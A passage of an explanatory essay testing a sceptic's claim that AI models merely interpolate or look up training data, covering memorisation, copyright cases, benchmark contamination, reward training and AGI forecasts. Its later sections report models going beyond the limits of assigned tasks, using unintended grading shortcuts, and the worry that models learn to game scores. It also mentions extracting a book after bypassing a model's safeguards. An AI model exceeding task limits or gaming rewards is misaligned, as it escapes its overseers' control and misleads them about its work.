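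This gives Bupe more support than the formula does. The theory predicted the individual outputs of trained convolutional networks with a median $r^2$ of 0.94 to 0.96 on four sets of images, and *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) likewise describes the result as "a kind of mosaic of training data". But the pieces are local patches that the network selects to fit their surroundings, so the result is unlike two photographs laid over each other. The theory fits less well, with a median $r^2$ of about 0.77, when the network includes attention, which connects distant parts of a picture. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that attention helps to turn the patches into coherent objects. Modern generators depend heavily on attention, and many, including Sora, work on a compressed code that a second network turns into pixels. "Patch mosaic" is therefore probably a poor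 description of the generators people use, though it describes small convolutional models well.

### Copies of training data

Bupe raised a copyright complaint on 15 February 2024, the day OpenAI announced Sora, objecting that generators remix work taken without consent. This could refer to copying particular works, imitating an artist's style, or training on works without a licence. Of these, only copying depends on what the model has stored.

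Some language models have stored large parts of books. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported in *Extracting books from production language models* that they had recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after bypassing its safeguards. They recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%. In 2025, Cooper and others had found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 50-token passages covering 42% of the same novel at least half the time. For Richard Kadrey's much less famous *Sandman Slim*, the figure was 0.13%.

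Copying is far rarer for images. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues picked the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, and generated 500 pictures from each image's caption. They found 109 near-copies, or about 0.03% of the images they tried, even though they had chosen the images most likely to be copied. The model also couldn't have stored most of its training set, because its main network has only about 860 million parameters and there were roughly two billion training images.

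There is evidence that both kinds of model memorize some works, mainly those that appear many times in the training data, but it doesn't show that every output is a remix of stored works.

### What the courts have decided

A California Assembly background paper counted more than 50 lawsuits over training AI on copyrighted works. The artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz brought one of the first against image generators in January 2023, according to Center for Art Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Artists' Intellectual Property* (2024). They sued Stability AI, which developed Stable Diffusion, along with Midjourney and DeviantArt. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick let them pursue the claim that the model contains copies of their work. Polity's *Generative AI and Copyright* (March 2026) still listed the case among those likely to shape the law.

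In the United States, the main question about training is whether it is fair use, an exception to copyright that depends partly on how much a use changes the work and whether it harms the market for the original. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not, and Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the models held compressed copies of the books, so his ruling on training didn't depend on whether they did. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a case brought by Kadrey and other authors, because they had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He warned that other companies might well lose on better evidence.

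British and German courts have looked more closely at what a model stores and reached opposite results. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected the photo agency Getty Images' claim that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy, because the model doesn't store the pictures. The court didn't rule on whether training the model infringed copyright, since Getty had dropped that claim for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain. Getty received permission to appeal. A week after the London judgment, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT could recite them in answer to simple prompts, and the court held that a model that has memorized a text in this way contains a copy of it. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court ruled that an exception for text and data mining had allowed the organization LAION to download a photographer's picture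 to build a dataset.

The two rulings on stored copies conflict less than they appear to, because the Munich court had the recited lyrics as evidence and the London court had no comparable evidence of stored photographs. Bupe's technical claim matters to this question, since Getty would have had a much stronger case if generators really worked by blending stored images. It matters much less to whether a company may copy works for training, which depends on things like where the copying happened, how the company got the works and whether it harms their market. Copyright generally doesn't protect a style, however a model learns to imitate it. The objection that a company took an artist's work without asking is just as strong if the model never reproduces any of it.

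## Benchmarks, emergent abilities, and the case against AGI forecasts

On 4 February 2025, Bupe argued that IQ tests given to language models measure lookup, and that a model should be compared with a search over its own training set. Psychologists design IQ tests for people who haven't seen the questions. A model that has stored passages from a novel may well have stored exam questions too. If the questions or their answers were in the model's training data, a problem known as benchmark contamination, a high score may only show that the model has memorized them.

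IQ scores give Bupe some support. In April 2025 Maxim Lott, who runs a website that gives IQ tests to AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on a public Mensa Norway test but only 116 on a test that had never been online. The tests may also have differed in difficulty. Still, o3 scored above the human average of 100 on questions it can't have looked up.

### Comparing a model with a search

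To run Bupe's comparison, a researcher would search the training data for the passages most similar to each test question and submit whatever answer they contained. If the search scored about as well as the model, the test would provide no evidence that the model was doing more than retrieval. If the search scored 20% and the model 90%, something other than retrieval would have to explain the 70-point difference.

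Deciding what counts as "similar" is hard. A search for the exact wording would miss a question if someone had changed the names and numbers. A more advanced program might recognize the same problem in a different story and adjust the answer, but then it would be doing much of what people mean by reasoning. So the comparison is informative only if the search is fairly simple.

Outsiders can't run even a simple search of the leading models' training data, because the companies keep it secret. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models and a tool for searching it, but those models are much weaker.

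Researchers can still look for signs of contamination by slightly changing a published question. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a puzzle that many children could solve. Given how many brothers and sisters Alice has, the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is Alice's sisters plus Alice. GPT-4 was almost always right with one pair of numbers and almost always wrong with another, although it could answer simpler questions about the same family.

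Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released after the team published the puzzle, did well on it but badly on a very similar unpublished puzzle about both Alice and Bob. The team then trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the published puzzle, and it too scored almost perfectly on that puzzle and poorly on the unpublished one. This makes contamination plausible for Claude but doesn't prove it, especially since the puzzle had been public for only about a month. These are also old models, and even in this study o1-preview and o3-mini were much steadier, though the team couldn't rule out contamination there either.

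### Questions that nobody has published

Secret questions are a more practical check. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems, nearly all of them unpublished. Problems in its hardest level, Tier 4, can take a specialist several days. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, or 6.25% (three of 48 problems) according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

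The first and last scores in that rise aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems in June 2026. In Tier 4 it fixed 12 problems and removed seven, so earlier models may have lost marks for correct answers. But that can't account for much of the change. Even if Epoch had marked the first models only on the 31 problems it later left unchanged, three right answers would have been about 10%. The new version has 41 private problems, of which Astra answered 40 correctly.

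OpenAI's role is a more obvious worry, since it funded the benchmark and can see some of the problems. In the original Tier 4, it had 28 problems with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20. If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions, they should have done better on the 28 than on the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 and ten of the 20. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved seven and eleven. Astra missed only one problem in the whole set, so it must have solved nearly all the withheld ones.

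That rules out the simplest version of Bupe's objection, in which the model has seen the question together with its answer. Looser kinds of lookup are still possible. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch allows models to look up papers, but the problem's author hadn't known about this one, and no check for leaked questions would have caught it. Still, finding such a paper and seeing how it applies is much more than copying an answer. GPT-5.2 Pro solved two other problems with numerical shortcuts their author hadn't intended, which works because the benchmark grades only the final answer.

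Contamination may matter more in computer security. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* compares two of OpenAI's figures for the model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39.0% on a version built from flaws of the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5% and 11.5% on the same two tests. Older flaws often have published write-ups that a model could have learned from, so lookup may well explain some of the drop, though the newer flaws may also be harder.

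Outsiders can work out Bupe's baseline for unsolved problems without seeing any training data, because a search would find no answer and so score about zero. The one risk is that a problem listed as open has a forgotten solution. In October 2025, for example, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, pointed out that GPT-5 had only found published solutions he didn't know about.

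Bloom has since helped to build a proper test. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and required a proof or disproof that a computer could check. Astra solved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. That is more than a search could achieve, and it isn't the only case of AI proving something new. But 3% is far below 97.6%. Problems that a mathematician has already solved are evidently much easier for these models, even when the solution is secret, perhaps because known techniques are enough to solve them.

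### Is choosing the data a kind of programming?

On 28 September 2025 Bupe made the broader claim that curating data is "implicit programming". On this view, developers who train a model on chosen examples of a behaviour have put the behaviour there themselves, much as if they had written code for it. Bupe had also posted a thread on 27 March 2024 about fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples.

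That is a fair description of a lot of fine-tuning. If a company pays people to write thousands of polite answers and trains a model on them, the company is responsible for the model's politeness. The claim is more doubtful when it covers abilities that nobody demonstrated in the training examples.

Another sceptical argument about such abilities is easy to confuse with Bupe's. An emergent ability is one that appears in larger models without being visible in smaller ones or deliberately trained. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the sudden jumps can come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a problem takes $n$ steps, the model gets each step right with probability $p$, and errors are independent. The probability of a completely correct answer is then

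$$P = p^n$$

On a ten-step problem, a model that gets 80% of steps right produces a correct answer 11% of the time. At 90% per step the figure is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%. Accuracy per step has risen by 15 points, but the score on a test with no partial credit has risen by 49. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the sudden jump in its scores became a steady improvement.

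This explains the shape of a graph but leaves open where the ability came from, so Bupe could be right about its source whether it arrived suddenly or gradually. Also, a model that now solves 60% of ten-step problems instead of 11% is far more useful, even if nothing abrupt happened inside it.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a better test of Bupe's claim. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described it in January 2025. The developers began with a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects where a program could check the answer. They supplied no worked solutions for this stage. For each problem the model wrote a group of attempts, which the program rewarded for correct answers and for following a set format. An attempt with reward $r_i$ then received the score

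$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose four attempts out of 16 are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the high-scoring attempts more probable and those of the others less so.

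After thousands of rounds, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers had become much longer, and it had started to recheck its steps and try other approaches. The developers had asked it to write out its reasoning first but hadn't shown it how to check its work.

Bupe could reply that the method only strengthens what the model already does now and then, and that the model had already been trained on a great deal of text in which people check their work. Under the formula, if all 16 attempts are wrong, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Yang Yue and colleagues found evidence for this limit in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Given enough attempts per problem, the original models solved at least as many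 problems as the versions trained with rewards.

The training text probably did supply the raw material, but calling the whole process programming is an exaggeration. The developers chose the problems and the marking scheme, and the model learned by trial and error which methods scored well. A maths teacher who sets exercises and marks only the answers is doing something similar. Bupe would have a stronger case if he questioned how robust the result was. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with worked examples as well as rewards, got 97% on a set of competition problems but only 59% on a version of the Alice puzzle about friends, as Nezhurina and colleagues report.

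### Scaling, and learning anything

In a thread of 2 March 2024, Bupe argued against the idea that scaling (using larger networks, more data and more computing power) will produce AGI. Bupe's reason presumably comes from the curve-fitting argument, since a model trained on more examples has smaller gaps to fill but is still filling gaps.

The essayist Gwern had already set out the opposing view. Gwern argued that small networks with little data memorize or learn superficial patterns, but that hard and varied enough problems force a large network into "true learning", because no collection of shortcuts will cover them all. Bupe's premise that a model is a fitted curve doesn't refute this argument, which is about which solution is easiest for the network. The curve that best fits a large and varied set of examples may have the same shape as the process that produced them, as the formula for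 the falling stone does.

Measurements of scaling don't settle the matter. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error $L$ falls smoothly with its number of parameters $N$, if data and computing power aren't the limit:

$$L \propto N^{-0.076}$$

By this formula, a model with ten times as many parameters has 16% less error, and halving the error takes about 9,000 times as many. Reducing the error therefore requires much larger models, but nobody knows how low it has to be for AGI, or whether predicting text is the right thing to measure.

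Besides scaling models, developers have since added training with rewards, tools such as web search, and ways for many copies of a model to work together. If systems like these reach AGI, Bupe could still say that scaling alone didn't achieve it. He might be right, but his argument would have been a poor guide to when AGI would arrive.

On 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3, Bupe distinguished between a system that can solve anything and one that can learn anything. The distinction is useful because a system could have a huge number of solutions and still be unable to learn a new skill. But neither standard can be met literally. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. And nothing can learn every possible rule from examples, because many different rules fit the same examples. So "anything" has to mean something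 like "anything a person can learn, with a similar amount of experience".

The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) comes close to testing that. It puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments with no instructions, so the model must discover the rules and the goal. The designers avoided language and outside knowledge, and found that people could solve every environment. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and it wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation it invented as it played.

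This is hard to describe as lookup, and it is learning in the ordinary sense. The difference between the two scores also shows that Astra doesn't retain what it learns on its own. A deployed model's weights normally don't change, so whatever Astra learns about a game lasts only as long as its notes or saved reasoning. A person who learns a game usually still knows it the next week. If Bupe means lasting learning, current models don't do it by themselves, though people disagree about whether good notes are an adequate substitute.

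### How near is AGI?

Leading researchers expect AGI soon. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected it within two to three years. Hassabis has proposed a demanding test, in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. Bupe used the same theory in the Sora threads as an example of what fitting data leaves out. Digg reported that on 25 November Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. Legg's term means roughly an agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, which is a less demanding standard than Hassabis's test.

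Both forecasters founded a company that builds these systems, and their forecasts are judgements, but results from the last two years fit those forecasts better than Bupe's skepticism. Scores on Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, and ARC-AGI-3, which its designers built around new problems, remained difficult for only about half a year. The best current reason to expect a longer wait is Astra's 3% on the open Erdős problems, although Bloom picked those partly for their difficulty, and no person had solved them either. Astra's abilities are also uneven. noze reports that, in OpenAI's own tables, Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, which was the lowest score of the models compared.

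### Does it have to reason to be dangerous?

There is no known post by Bupe on existential risk, no known dated AGI forecast from him, and no known exchange about either between him and AI proponents, people worried about the risk or fellow sceptics. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. It became widely debated in public in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, published a resignation post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people were alarmed to learn that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more.

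Some sceptics do draw conclusions about risk from the limits of language models. The computer scientist Cal Newport doesn't believe that agents based on them can, on their own, become superintelligent and create existential risk, because he considers their abilities too uneven and limited. This is a reasonable form of argument, but it depends on what the models can do, so new results can overturn it. A cruder version, that a model isn't dangerous because it doesn't reason, fails because things that don't reason, such as viruses, can do great harm. A program that can break into computers is dangerous whether or not its method counts as interpolation.

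According to noze, Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws while OpenAI was testing it on recent ones, and OpenAI told the software's maintainers. The company also tests whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond the limits of that task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.2% with its usual safeguards off, where lower is better, and Astra scored 0.0%. These results are a long way from a threat to humanity, and Astra's score suggests that developers can reduce such behaviour. But the test measured what the models did, so people could see that some of it was unwanted without settling whether the models were reasoning.

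Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long worried that models trained for high scores will learn to get the scores instead of helping people. This worry is consistent with Bupe's description of a model as a function fitted to data. Such a function does whatever reduced the error or raised the reward in training, which may differ from what its developers wanted. Bupe also points out that nothing guarantees the fit outside the training data. This applies to good behaviour as much as to correct answers.
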